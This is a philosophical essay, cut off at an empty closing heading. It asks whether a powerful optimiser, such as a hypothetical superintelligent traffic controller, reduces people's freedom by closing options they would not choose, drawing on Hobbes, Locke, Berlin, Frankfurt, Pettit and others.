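# Whether a powerful optimiser reduces freedom by removing options people would not choose

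## The case, and two ways of interfering with a choice

Much of the work on freedom of choice in political philosophy and welfare economics concerns people who cannot do what they want, such as a prisoner who would like to leave. A narrower problem arises when somebody removes an option that a person would not have taken anyway. The person still wants what they wanted before, and still gets it. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether that person is now less free, and about whether anything of value has been lost.

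The problem also comes up in writing about artificial intelligence, because a capable enough system might rearrange other people's surroundings in great detail while serving them well. On LessWrong, a forum for writing about rationality and AI, a participant called winstonne argued that a powerful agent's value system can take away other agents' freedom. Another commenter replied with the case of a self-driving car planning a route. A superintelligent traffic controller that is trying to help knows which route the car will pick and adjusts the lights to make that route smoother and safer. On any other route, the car would hit red lights and go slower. In the commenter's harsher version, if the car left the route its own algorithm ranks best, some of the lights would fail to turn on and the car would be stuck permanently, but nobody ever sees this happen because the car never leaves that route.

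The commenter thought the harsher version was definitely a loss of freedom, but also that it has no effects and is not really worth worrying about.

To winstonne, this was more of an engineering problem than what they had in mind, so they offered other examples. A machine covers the Earth in paperclip production and leaves no room for other values. Demand for cheap food replaces forest and grassland with single-crop fields. The traffic controller takes up city planning and bulldozes car-free neighbourhoods for a 5 per cent gain in traffic flow. The commenter answered that these examples seem bad for reasons unrelated to freedom, and that people object to the bulldozing because they like neighbourhoods more than rubble. When winstonne replied that a person who values a walkable neighbourhood and is stuck in rubble can reach fewer states, the commenter pointed out that the argument works equally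 well in reverse, since someone who valued rubble would lose out if a walkable neighbourhood replaced it. Anyone who likes both freedom and pleasant streets can easily take the loss of pleasant streets for a loss of freedom.

The commenter therefore proposed looking for examples in which the states available to an agent change but the best of them stays the same. This is good advice because the residents of the bulldozed neighbourhood lose both their favourite outcome and other options, so unease about their case could come from either loss. If the favourite outcome stays available, any remaining unease must come from something other than losing it.

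### Options, objectives and optimisers

An *option set* contains all the alternatives that a person could bring about in a given situation. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2024) defines a choice by its options in much the same way. He requires the options to be mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive, so the chooser can take only one of them and has no alternatives outside the set. For an agent that acts over time, "available state space" expresses the same idea.

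Which options go into the set depends on how one describes the agent, as the forum exchange showed. winstonne wanted AI systems to treat other agents' freedoms as boundaries on what they optimise, partly so that the systems would not have to infer what those agents value. The commenter replied that such a system must still model people as, for example, free to turn left or right but not free to fly. The commenter also saw no contradiction between an agent that plans as if many actions are possible and a perfect predictor that treats all but one as impossible, because the two take different points of view. Pettit likewise separates social freedom, which other people can take away, from the metaphysical question of free will. In this report, an option belongs to the set when the person would succeed in taking it if they tried, so even if the controller knows for certain which route the car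 will take, that knowledge does not remove the other routes.

An agent's *objective* is the ranking or goal by which it compares its options, and its *optimum* is the option that ranks highest. An *optimiser* is an agent that steers the world towards states that rank high by its objective. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, suggested a way to measure how much steering it does. The measure uses the fraction of all possible states, by count or by some other measure, that the optimiser ranks at least as high as the state it reached. If that fraction is one in a million, a random draw would do as well only once in a million tries, and the optimiser has exerted about 20 bits of power, since 2^20 is roughly a million.

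This figure depends only on the optimiser's own ranking. Suppose two controllers rank outcomes only by how smoothly traffic flows. If they smooth traffic equally well, they score the same, even if one also blocks every road that nobody is using. The idea of a powerful optimiser doesn't imply that it will close off unchosen options or give it a reason to leave them open.

### Three roads

The traffic controller both spoils the other routes and improves the route that the car will take. A smaller example separates these two effects. A driver can get to work by road A, B or C, and values them at 10, 7 and 4. The option set is {A, B, C}, the optimum is A, and the best value available is 10.

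Now somebody closes B and C, which shrinks the option set to {A}. The driver still ranks the roads as before, still takes A, and still gets 10. This is an *optimum-preserving restriction*, which removes options without changing the person's objective or optimum. In the mathematics of optimisation, a constraint "binds" if the agent could do better without it, so this one does not bind. *Another look at slack*, an essay on the room for manoeuvre that people have left over, is based on the distinction between removing options, which every constraint does, and binding, which only some do. The essay uses "slack" to mean the absence of binding constraints, and treats freedom as mostly a matter of whether socially imposed constraints exist at all. By those definitions, the driver who loses B and C has as much slack as before but less freedom.

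If somebody closes A instead, the driver's objective is again unchanged, but the best remaining road is B and the best value falls from 10 to 7. We don't need a special theory of freedom to see what is wrong here, because the driver wanted to take A and no longer can.

In a third kind of interference, somebody persuades the driver to prefer C without closing any roads. This is a *preference change*, an intervention that alters the person's objective and may leave every option open. Persuasion and closure can also occur together, which gives four combinations.

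| | Objective kept | Objective changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Options kept** | All three roads stay open and the driver goes on preferring A. | All three roads stay open, but a campaign persuades the driver to prefer C. |
| **Options cut** | Somebody closes B and C, and the driver takes A as before. (Or somebody closes A, and the driver falls back on B.) | Somebody closes A and also persuades the driver to prefer C. |

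The lower left cell contains two very different events, and only the closing of B and C preserves the person's best option. So besides asking whether an intervention removed options or changed what somebody wants, we have to ask whether their best option is still available.

The right-hand column raises a difficulty that closing B and C does not. Suppose the campaign works so well that the driver now values C at 10, B at 7 and A at 4, and so takes C. That choice is worth 10 by the new ranking but 4 by the old one. Anyone judging whether the campaign did the driver good has to decide which ranking to use, and the two give opposite impressions. The difficulty is worse in the lower right cell, where the driver has lost the road they used to love and reports no loss. When somebody closes B and C, the driver's ranking stays the same and the driver gets 10 both before and after, so any objection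 to the closure can't be that somebody has tampered with what the driver wants.

Deception does not fit the table well. If the controller tells the driver that B is shut when it is open, the road is still there and the driver's ranking of the roads has not changed, so the lie belongs in the upper left cell with the case in which nobody does anything. Pettit still counts the lie as a hindrance, because he holds that misleading someone about an option's availability or character can hinder that option. A case in the upper left cell can therefore still involve a hindrance. This complication does not arise in the road example, where the driver has true beliefs about all three roads.

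The example also assumes that the driver will certainly want A and that A will certainly be available. Most people like having a spare road in case of floods, roadworks or a change of mind. Those are good reasons, but they make B and C useful as insurance, which is a benefit economists can measure. Removing the uncertainty leaves the harder question of whether losing B and C reduces the driver's freedom even when they aren't needed as insurance.

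### Removing an option and penalising it

In the milder version of the traffic case the other routes are slow, and in the harsher version they leave the car stranded. In Pettit's terms, preventing somebody from taking an option X removes it from the choice, while adding a drawback to X replaces it with a different option, X-minus. X-minus counts as a different option only if the agent cares about the drawback.

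A toll on road B that the driver minds by 5 points changes the option set to A, B-minus and C, valued at 10, 2 and 4. There are still three ways to get to work, so a person who only counted options would find nothing missing. The driver, who was going to take A, still gets 10. A toll on A instead would make the driver worse off. If the driver minds it by 2 points, A-minus is worth 8 and is still the best road. If the driver minds it by 5, A-minus is worth 5 and the driver switches to B, which is worth 7.

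Philosophers disagree about whether a toll on B reduces freedom in the way that closing B does. Pettit thinks it is counterintuitive to deny that changing someone's options reduces their freedom in that choice. He mentions a rival view, defended by other philosophers, that only prevention takes freedom away. Its defenders can still say that the toll takes away some freedom, because it prevents the driver from taking B without paying. Both sides can agree that the toll removes an option, but they differ over whether to describe that option as B or as B-without-paying.

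Whether the stranded car has lost options also depends on how the options are described. In the harsher version, the car can still turn off the chosen route, but it will then sit there for ever and cannot arrive by another route. If the options are turns, the controller has attached an enormous penalty to some of them, but if they are completed journeys, it has removed all but one. It is better to count completed journeys here, since the purpose of the car's routing is to get it to its destination.

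Surprisingly, Pettit's account implies that even the controller's improvement to one route is a small loss of freedom. He notes that an offer a person can refuse adds an option, because the person may now do X and take the reward or do X and decline it. An offer the person cannot refuse replaces X, just as a penalty does, and reduces freedom in the same way, however welcome it is. The smoother lights are an offer of this second kind, so on Pettit's account the controller has replaced every route in the set, including the one it improved. Some readers will take this as a reason to doubt the account, but it at least shows how much freedom, as Pettit understands it, differs from benefit.

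### Unchosen options and dominated ones

Road B is an *unchosen option*, one that this driver would not take but another reasonable person might. Perhaps B is a slower coastal road that somebody with a free morning would prefer. There could also be a road D, identical to A except that drivers must stop for ten minutes at a barrier that serves no purpose. D is a *dominated option*, one that no rational person would take while a particular better option, here A, is available.

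The driver ignores both B and D, but losing B is different from losing D. A offers everything D did, without the wait, but it does not have the coast, which B did. Someone who doesn't mind losing D could therefore still object to losing B. This means that examples like D are poor support for the claim that options are worthless unless somebody takes them. The claim that every lost option is a loss of freedom is hard to defend for D, even if it is right about B.

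Neither label is permanent. B is unchosen given one driver's objective, but it would be the best route for someone else. D is dominated because of the other routes that are open, so it may become the best way to work if somebody closes A.

### What welfare has to do with it

Welfarism is the view that the value of a state of affairs depends only on how well off individuals are in it. Bramble's *Welfarism* distinguishes pure and impure forms. Pure welfarists hold that only levels of well-being matter, and that things can get better only if some being becomes better off in some way. Impure welfarists also count other facts about well-being, such as how it is distributed, what kind it is, or whether the people who have it deserve it.

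Under the pure form of welfarism, if the driver is as well off on A with the other roads shut as with them open, and nobody else uses those roads, then the two situations are equally good. A pure welfarist can grant that the driver has become less free, but not that this makes things worse in itself. The impure form does not obviously allow that conclusion either, because closing B and C changes none of the further facts on Bramble's list. The driver has the same kind of well-being as before and deserves it as much, and the distribution of well-being is unchanged.

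The welfarist view has some merit here. Bramble quotes the philosopher Simon Keller, who thinks opponents of welfarism should hesitate when their view recommends making some people worse off for the sake of a value that does no one any good. Suppose that keeping roads B and C open takes funds from the upkeep of A, so that the driver gets 9 from A instead of 10, and in return has two roads they will never use. A defender of unchosen options has to explain why the driver should welcome this exchange.

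The argument from welfarism depends on its "if". The number 10 represents where A stands in the driver's ranking, and treating it as a measure of how well off the driver is requires a further claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the standard division of theories of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. A hedonist, who thinks well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, would ask how the drive feels. A desire theorist would ask whether the driver wants anything besides a good road, such as to have alternatives. An objective list theorist, who thinks some things are good for people whether or not they want them, could count freedom among those things, in which case closing B and C directly makes the driver worse off.

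The LessWrong commenter judged both whether the driver lost freedom and whether the loss matters, and a reader could disagree with either judgement. The first question is whether a driver who was always going to take A loses any freedom when B and C are removed. Pettit distinguishes accounts on which only hindering the preferred option reduces freedom from accounts on which hindering any option does. The second question is whether someone who judges states of affairs by welfare alone can count what happened as a loss.

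## Thought experiments about a closed door nobody tries

Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about people in the driver's position, usually by imagining someone who never tries to open a closed door. They built these cases for different purposes, so the details matter.

### The tennis court

In the 1640s and 1650s Thomas Hobbes and John Bramhall, an Anglican bishop, disputed whether people act freely if earlier causes make their actions necessary. Hobbes defined a free agent as somebody who has not finished deliberating, and liberty as the absence of external impediments to action. Bramhall objected that the two definitions conflict. A man may be deliberating whether to play tennis while the door of the court is locked, which makes him free by the first definition and unfree by the second. Later he may decide not to play, because he feels unwell or doesn't want to risk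 his money, when nothing external prevents him from playing. He has then stopped deliberating, so he is unfree by the first definition and free by the second.

Hobbes assumed that the man does not know about the lock, and answered that it is "no impediment to him that the door is shut" until he has a will to play, which he cannot have before he finishes deliberating. For Hobbes, an impediment is something that opposes an endeavour, and the man has made no endeavour yet. As *Liberty and Leviathan* (2005) explains, Hobbes thought that making up one's mind ends the liberty of being uncommitted. Impediments matter only after that, when there is a will for them to oppose.

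Later philosophers mostly discuss a single combined case, in which the man decides against tennis while the court is locked and never finds out. Pettit (2009), in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, generalises Hobbes's answer into the view that being stopped from doing something you don't intend to do leaves your choice free. This is the *non-frustration* account of freedom, which requires only the preferred option to be open. Because the man doesn't know about the lock, it can't influence his decision, worry him or humiliate him. If he has lost any freedom, it is only because he could not have played.

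On Hobbes's view, closing roads B and C leaves the driver as free as before, because the driver never tries to take them. Closing road A makes the driver less free, because the driver does try to take it.

Another of Bramhall's objections bears on the difference between closing a road and changing what the driver wants. Hobbes believed that whenever a man leaves something undone, external causes made him leave it undone. Bramhall asked why those causes are not external impediments too, in which case nobody is free to do anything except what he actually does. Hobbes replied that a cause which takes away the endeavour itself is not an impediment, because it leaves no endeavour to oppose. He was defending determinism and had no political campaigns in mind, but his reply applies to them. By his reasoning, a campaign that stops the driver wanting to use B does not impede him, and neither does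 closing B once the campaign has succeeded.

### Locke's locked room

Locke, in *An Essay, Book II, Chapter XXI*, imagines that somebody carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person he longs to see. The man wakes, is delighted with the company and stays willingly. Locke thinks it clear both that the stay is voluntary and that the man is not at liberty to leave.

Locke can say both because he defines liberty as the power to do an action or forbear from it, whichever the mind prefers. The man in the room can stay if he prefers to, but he couldn't leave if he preferred that instead. Locke writes that voluntary is the opposite of involuntary, and that something can be both voluntary and necessary. He also gives the example of a paralysed man who would rather sit still than move.

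Hobbes, by contrast, told Bramhall that he took all voluntary acts to be free. He and Locke could therefore agree on every fact about the room and still disagree about whether the man in it is free. They also disagree about the paralysed man. Hobbes said that a man in bonds lacks liberty while a lame man lacks only the power to walk, because the lame man's impediment is in himself. Locke held that both lack freedom. This disagreement doesn't affect the example of the roads, because somebody other than the driver closes them.

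The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* points out that Locke's man doesn't know he can't leave, because he was asleep when he arrived. So he can't have talked himself into liking the room because he is stuck there. He wanted the company before anybody locked the door, much as the driver preferred A before anybody closed B and C.

By Locke's definition, the driver's freedom depends on how many roads are shut. If somebody closes only B, the driver is no longer free to take B, but can still take A or refuse it by taking C. If somebody then closes C, only A remains, and the driver can no longer refuse it. The journey to work is now just like the stay in the locked room. Neither closure removes the driver's best option, but the second reduces freedom more by Locke's definition because it also removes the freedom to refuse A.

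### Berlin's doors and the contented prisoner

In his 1958 lecture on two concepts of liberty, Isaiah Berlin described oppression as the part that other people play in frustrating a person's wishes, a view close to Hobbes's. By 1969 he had changed his account so that the extent of a person's negative freedom, meaning freedom from obstruction by others, depended on which doors are open, how many there are, how open they are and what they lead to. Doors the person doesn't intend to try also count. On this *non-interference* account, every option must be open for a person to be fully free.

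Berlin's reason for the change was an argument about adapting one's wishes to one's circumstances. Pettit reconstructs it for a choice between two options, one of them closed. With Berlin's own example of a prison, the steps are these:

1. Suppose that a person is free in a choice as long as the option they prefer is open.
2. A prisoner can stay in his cell or leave it. The door is locked and he prefers to leave, so he is unfree in this choice.
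3. He comes to prefer staying. The door remains locked.
4. The option he prefers is now open, so by the supposition he is free in this choice.
5. But nobody can make themselves free just by adapting what they want to what their gaoler allows.
6. So the supposition is false, and freedom in the choice requires the other door to be open too.

In Berlin's words, "I need only contract or extinguish my wishes and I am made free." He meant this as a reduction to absurdity.

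Steps 2 to 4 follow from the supposition and the facts about the cell, so a defender of Hobbes has to reject step 5. That position is possible, since the contented prisoner meets no opposition, but few people now hold it. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, reports a consensus among political philosophers that adapting to constraints does not set a person free.

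Pettit also puts the difference between Hobbes and Berlin into probabilities. Let P(A) be the probability that the person chooses A, and P(Int if A) the probability that somebody would interfere if they did. For Hobbes, freedom becomes more likely as this sum falls:

P(A) × P(Int if A) + P(B) × P(Int if B)

For Berlin, both of the "Int if" terms must be low, whatever the person will choose. With three roads, B and C closed and the driver certain to take A, the sum is 1×0 + 0×1 + 0×1 = 0, so Hobbes finds no unfreedom. Berlin finds that interference would be certain on two of the three roads.

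The formula also shows why a preference change must be distinguished from a restriction. Suppose somebody closes A while the driver still wants it. The sum rises to 1. Then a campaign persuades the driver to prefer C, which is open, and the sum falls back to zero. A is still closed, but the driver now chooses a road with no interference, and on the non-frustration account that cancels the closure. If the campaign comes before the closure, the sum never rises above zero. By this measure, anyone with enough influence over what people want could close nearly every road and leave everyone free. Berlin's condition blocks the cancellation because the campaign changes only what the driver chooses, not the terms for interference.

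Costella gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans all universities that teach medicine, and Bob comes to prefer farming. One formal way to compare the freedom in two sets of options is to pool them, find the options the person thinks best, and count how many of those each set contains. By Bob's original preferences, the ban made him less free, because medicine was the best option and was available only before the ban. If we use his new preferences, he is as free as before, because both sets contain farming. By the same method, closing roads B and C does not reduce freedom, because A, the road the person thinks best, is in both sets.

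Someone can consistently think that Bob lost freedom and that the driver did not. On Costella's definition, people form adaptive preferences when they lose their best option and then downgrade it because it is unavailable. The driver has not lost a best option or downgraded anything. A defender of the non-frustration account could therefore amend it so that having one's preferred option is enough for freedom unless the preference arose by adapting to a constraint. On the amended account, Bob and the prisoner are unfree, but the driver has lost no freedom.

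So Berlin's argument applies to the driver only with an additional premise, that a person's freedom depends on their current situation and not on where their wishes came from. If that premise is right, the contented prisoner and the driver are in the same position, since each prefers an open option and doesn't want the closed one. The premise is plausible for locks. If two prisoners are in identical cells, and one always liked small rooms while the other learned to like them, it would be odd to say that only the second is unfree to leave. The case of Locke's man, who never adapted, supports the same judgement.

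### The Groucho Marx difficulty

Berlin's position needs a test for whether a door is open when nobody tries it. A natural test is that an option is open to a person who would get it if they preferred it. A problem for this wording is Groucho Marx's joke that he would not want to join any club that would have him as a member.

Suppose a club would admit Groucho, but he wants to join only clubs that refuse him. The test is whether he would get in if he preferred to join. He would prefer to join only if the club had refused him, so in that case he would not get in. The test therefore classes membership as closed to him, although he could join today.

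The repair is to hold the club's actual attitude fixed and vary only what Groucho wants. He would then get in, so the door is open. The club's attitude has to include how its members are disposed to respond to him, not just what they are doing at the moment. If they would bolt the door as soon as he reached for the handle, membership was never available to him, even if the door looks open.

### Free in one choice, less free overall

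Some philosophers accept Berlin's conclusion and remove preferences from the definition of freedom altogether. *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom* (Carter and Kramer, 2008) defends a "pure negative" conception, on which a person is unfree to do something if and only if other people's conduct or dispositions prevent them from doing it. On this view, the contented prisoner is as unfree to leave as the miserable one, and the driver is unfree to take B or C.

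In this paper, Carter and Kramer reply to Dowding and van Hees, who agree in *Counterfactual Success and Negative Freedom* that Berlin's problem arises once preferences enter the definition of freedom, but find that leaving them out also has counterintuitive results. Carter and Kramer take Dowding and van Hees's central claim to be that even pure negative theories must let a person's preferences help determine their freedom. They respond by distinguishing two kinds of dependence. Freedom would depend on preferences directly if wanting something were itself part of what makes a person free, as in step 1 of Berlin's argument, and they reject that. It depends on them indirectly when a person's wishes affect what other people do, which in turn affects the person's freedom. Carter and Kramer consider this indirect dependence unavoidable and see nothing wrong with it.

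Suppose a jailer asks a prisoner every morning whether he wants to leave, and locks the cell for the day only if the prisoner says yes. One morning the prisoner, who has come to like the cell, truthfully says no. The jailer leaves the door unlocked, so the prisoner could walk out at noon if he changed his mind. Coming to like the cell really has made him free to leave, because it changed what the jailer did.

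Carter and Kramer can accept this and still find the prisoner's *overall* freedom lacking. According to *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview with Carter, his *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) was the first whole book about the difficulties of measuring overall freedom. Overall freedom includes the combinations of things a person could do. The prisoner can say in the morning that he wants to go, or he can walk out at noon, but unlike a person without a gaoler, he can't do both on the same day. So adapting may free the prisoner in one choice while leaving him less free overall than somebody whom nobody guards.

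This reply partly weakens step 5. On this view, people sometimes do free themselves by adapting, and the reply also explains the feeling that they have not fully succeeded. But it applies only where the adaptation changes somebody's behaviour. In Berlin's example the door stays locked throughout, and Carter and Kramer agree with him that the prisoner gains nothing.

The driver loses considerable overall freedom. Over two days, three open roads allow nine different pairs of journeys, while one open road allows only one. This kind of counting may or may not be a good measure of freedom, but in every version of it, the loss doesn't depend on whether the driver wanted to use B.

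The definition refers to other people's conduct but not to their motives. That matters if B and C closed through neglect, because whoever ran the road network spent nothing on roads without traffic. Philosophers often analyse freedom as the absence of intentionally imposed constraints, and on that view the closures might not reduce freedom. Hindriks (2017), in *Freedom Under an Indifferent Dictator*, argues that the relevant constraints are those for which somebody is morally responsible, and that a restriction due to indifference can be as disrespectful as one due to ill will. If an optimiser closed unused roads as a by-product of smoothing traffic, the closures would more naturally be attributed to indifference than to ill will. If Hindriks is right, the people answerable for the optimiser can't excuse the closures by saying that nobody intended them.

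### The intervener who never intervenes

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a case in which, unlike those above, nobody shuts a door. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, and he watches Jones make up his mind. If Jones were about to decide on something else, Black would make him decide on that action instead. Jones decides on it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

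Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have stopped him. But Black played no part in what happened, so it seems wrong to excuse Jones just because Black was ready to intervene.

The traffic controller from the forum exchange resembles Black. In the harsher version, the lights fail only if the car leaves its chosen route, and it never does. In a similar version of the three-road example, all the roads are open, but a controller would lower a gate across B or C if the driver turned towards it. The driver takes A, so the gates stay up. This controller would block a road, whereas Black would interfere with the decision itself. A closer copy of Black would make the driver prefer A at the first sign that the driver was leaning towards B.

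Suppose the driver had promised to pick up a colleague who lives on B, and takes A because it is quicker. Neither controller excuses the driver's decision to break the promise, since the driver had never heard of either and would have decided the same way without them. But we might hesitate to blame the driver for the colleague being left at the kerb, because nobody could have driven there.

Frankfurt's case doesn't settle whether the driver is still free, because its conclusion is about responsibility. Hobbes would call the driver free, because nothing opposed anything the driver tried to do. Locke would call the trip voluntary but deny that the driver was at liberty to take B. Under Carter and Kramer's definition, the driver was also not free to take B, because the definition includes "dispositions" and the controller is disposed to stop the driver from taking B even while the gate is up.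 The repaired Groucho test gives the same result, because it holds fixed how the controller would respond, and the driver would not get through.

Frankfurt's conclusion implies that the driver remains free only if we also assume that anyone responsible for an action had all the freedom worth having in that choice. Pettit, in a passing reference to Frankfurt, notes only that a man who has no will to play tennis refuses willingly and may even be responsible for refusing. Berlin can agree and still consider the man unfree to play.

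Critics of Frankfurt have also questioned whether Black can leave Jones without alternatives. Black needs a sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes that earlier events determine what Jones does, which people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not accept. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided differently. This objection may rescue the principle that Frankfurt attacked, but it does little for the driver, because being able to start turning towards B before the gate comes down is very different from being able to get to work by B.

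Frankfurt's case shows that a restriction can exist without any visible barrier. A photograph of the junction would show three open roads whether or not the controller was on duty. Pettit goes further and argues that a controller with the power to close road B takes away freedom even if they would never choose to use it.

### What intuitions about cases can establish

The non-frustration account says that closing an option never reduces a person's freedom unless they prefer that option, so one sound counterexample is enough to refute it. Berlin's prisoner is a good counterexample for anyone who accepts step 5. For anyone who doesn't, the argument shows what they must accept to keep Hobbes's view. The consensus Costella reports is evidence about the judgements of political philosophers, many of whom first met the problem through Berlin's own examples.

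Part of the disagreement is about words. People say both that the man stays in the locked room freely and that he is not free to leave it. These claims are consistent, and Locke uses different terms for the two facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes a further sense, in which liberty is "more about going through the right doors for the right reasons" than about how many are open. In this sense, a person with every road open can still be unfree if they are controlled by a passion they would rather not have. A critic of the campaign for road C probably has this sense in mind, but it doesn't support a complaint about closing B and C, because closing them doesn't change the driver's reasons for taking A.

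Prison examples also involve more than a closed door. A prisoner has lost his work, his privacy and almost everything else he might do, and some of our reluctance to call him free may come from that. Suppose instead that a landlord locks the roof terrace, and a tenant who used to like it then loses interest. It is still wrong to say that the tenant has become free to use the terrace, so the judgement behind step 5 still holds, but we no longer feel that something terrible has happened. Cases like these are fairly good evidence that closing an unwanted door takes away some freedom, but poor evidence of how much it takes away or whether that is bad for anyone.

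The cases are also hard to imagine as described. Readers are told that the driver will certainly never want B, but they know that people change their minds, so they may judge that the driver has lost something because B might have been useful after all. Road D avoids this problem because it is the same as A except for a pointless stop. Berlin would still say that closing D reduces freedom. He rejected the idea that a law forbidding what no sane person could wish to do is no restraint on freedom, because it lets those in power coerce people and then deny having done so. But that is a reason to distrust the people who decide what is sane. If the driver seems to lose something when B is closed but nothing when D is closed, people may care about having options that somebody could sensibly want, rather than about closed doors as such.

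## Thought experiments about a benevolent controller

Suppose the traffic controller is a human official, and she reopens roads B and C. She can still lower a gate across any road whenever she likes, but she is fond of the driver and never will. The driver could now get to work by all three roads, so on Berlin's account the driver's freedom is no longer reduced. Pettit disagrees, because the driver is using the roads with the official's permission.

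Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces this idea to ancient Rome, where a slave counted as unfree however much latitude the master allowed, because the slave depended on the master's will. His modern example is an employer who could fire employees for speaking out about the government but lets them say what they like at election time. Pettit says these employees have latitude but not liberty. An agent dominates a choice if they can interfere in it more or less at will, even if they never do. (This sense of "dominate" is unrelated to dominated options like road D.) On the *non-domination* account, a person is fully free in a choice only if every option is open and nobody can close one at will.

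### The flattered doorkeeper

Pettit's argument for this account copies Berlin's argument about the prisoner who learns to like his cell, with a doorkeeper in place of the lock:

1. Suppose that a person is free in a choice as long as every option is open.
2. A doorkeeper is disposed to close door B, so the person is unfree in this choice.
3. The person flatters the doorkeeper until he likes them and would no longer close B.
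4. Every option is now open, so by the supposition the person is free.
5. But nobody can make themselves free by fawning on whoever has power over them.
6. So the supposition is false, and freedom also requires that no doorkeeper has the power to close a door at will.

Pettit calls the absurd result "liberation by ingratiation", as Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, reports.

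The two arguments look similar when put in terms of Pettit's probabilities. Adapting changes only P(B), the chance that the person chooses B, which is irrelevant to freedom on Berlin's view. Flattery still meets Berlin's requirement because it lowers P(Int if B), the chance of interference if the person chooses B. If a month of compliments cuts the chance that the doorkeeper would shut B from nine in ten to one in ten, Berlin has to say that the compliments made the person freer.

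This is why Pettit considers non-interference an unstable middle position. People who hold it have already rejected Hobbes's view because they think nobody becomes free by adjusting to whoever controls the door. Fawning on that person is another way of adjusting, so Pettit thinks they should either adopt non-domination or return to Hobbes's view and accept that the contented prisoner is free.

The two cases differ, though, because the door stays locked when the prisoner adapts, whereas the doorkeeper stops blocking the way when somebody flatters him. Carter and Kramer accept this indirect kind of dependence on preferences. A prisoner who persuades a parole board to release him has become free by pleasing people with power over him, and nobody finds that absurd. Pettit could answer that release ends the board's power, whereas flattery leaves the doorkeeper's power intact. But then step 5 relies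 on the claim that the remaining power takes away freedom, which the argument was supposed to prove.

### How likely the interference is

Kramer denies that flattery gains anyone a new freedom, even if only prevention can take freedom away. In his example, which Moen retells, Barry the bully stops Ernest from eating an apple at time t1 but lets him eat it at t6, after Ernest has spent the interval flattering him. At t1 Ernest was not free to eat the apple immediately, but he was already free to eat it at t6, since he only had to flatter Barry first.

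Barry does stop Ernest from eating the apple at t6 without flattering anyone. The official restricts the driver in the same way if she opens B and C only on days when the driver has greeted her respectfully. Without the official, there would be six combinations, because the driver could greet her or not and take any of three roads. With her there are four, three with the greeting and one without, and greeting her doesn't restore the other two. A defender of non-interference can therefore say that the doorkeeper has reduced the flatterer's freedom even though the flatterer gets through the door.

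This reply does not work in the case of the kind official, who asks for nothing and so leaves all six combinations available. The two sides really do disagree about this case. *Being Free, Feeling Free: Race, Gender and Republican Domination* attributes to Robert Goodin, Frank Jackson, Carter and Kramer the view that people are unfree in proportion to how likely interference is. On this view, if there is one chance in a thousand that the official will close B, the driver loses a thousandth of the freedom that certain closure would take away, and loses none if there is no chance of closure.

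One reason to prefer this view is that everyone is exposed to interference, such as from a rogue police officer or an opportunistic mugger. If exposure alone made people unfree, nobody could be free. Pettit and his fellow republican Quentin Skinner reply that they want to stop people from interfering with impunity, not to make interference impossible. The political theorist Keith Dowding points out that lawbreakers often go unpunished. But Pettit's standard, which he calls the eyeball test, is modest. The law protects people well enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

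Moen further objects that this answer still leaves people depending indirectly on other people's wills. Officials have to enforce the protections, and the social norms needed to keep those officials honest can change. He also argues that enforceable rights would serve both ideals, since they make interference less likely and harder to get away with. He sees no practical difference between the institutions the two sides need at the level of protection the eyeball test requires. In the driver's town, both sides could support a law against closing roads without a hearing, if only because the next official may be less friendly to the driver.

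The disagreement remains only in the imaginary case where the official is certain to be kind. Pettit insists that interference must be outside her power, not merely improbable. But certainty about her kindness also removes much of what makes living under somebody's power unpleasant. People in that position watch what they say, which is a real burden. If the official would stay kind whatever the driver did, the driver would have no reason to be so careful. Readers who still feel uneasy may be objecting to the power alone, or may not quite believe in the kindness, since hardly anyone has met a person that reliable.

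### Unfreedom or inferiority

The philosopher Niko Kolodny agrees that something is wrong with having a master, but he doubts that lack of freedom best describes the problem. According to Pettit's account of Kolodny's 2023 book, the problem is subordination, meaning that one person ranks below another in a social hierarchy. Kolodny allows that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable, but he thinks inferiority is more obviously so.

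He also objects that non-domination makes people worry about how someone treats them in a merely possible world, when they should attend to the actual one. And since groups can have wills, he thinks it implies that any set of people who could join forces against you already dominates you. There are always such sets, so nobody could escape domination.

Pettit answers both by separating what is possible *for* an agent from the possibility *that* an agent will come to exist. It is possible for the official to close B this afternoon because she has the switch. In a town without gates, it is merely possible that the council will install some and put somebody in charge of them. Drivers in both towns have reason to worry in proportion to the probability of a closure. But only the first town has somebody with power over drivers now, and that is a fact about the actual world.

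The same distinction applies to groups. Strangers who could combine against someone but don't know it have no joint power yet. In Pettit's example, hostile racists in a café dominate a newcomer once each knows the others would back him in telling the newcomer to leave.

This seems a good answer to the charge that domination is only hypothetical. But it doesn't show that the power takes away freedom, rather than being objectionable for some other reason. For that, Pettit relies on etymology and common usage, in which a "master" is somebody with power over others. He also concedes that both theories may start from the same examples, slavery and caste, and quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that their wrongness is "heavily overdetermined". These examples involve so many wrongs at once that we can't use them to decide which theory is right.

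The driver's case is more useful here because nobody in it notices any difference in rank. As Pettit describes Kolodny's account, subordination requires that the parties register the inequality in some way and that they be individual natural persons. So a controller the driver has never heard of does not subordinate the driver, and an AI controller could not subordinate anyone. Pettit's own account gives the opposite result, since he holds that people who later learn that somebody had such power over them learn that they were not fully free at the time.

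Even so, Pettit would give the driver's complaint little weight. He thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for flourishing in a particular society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. He adds that people may need no protection against interference that deprives them of something trivial. The power to close a coastal road to someone with a better route is nearly trivial, unlike the power to close every road out of town.

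### Obstacles that nobody intended

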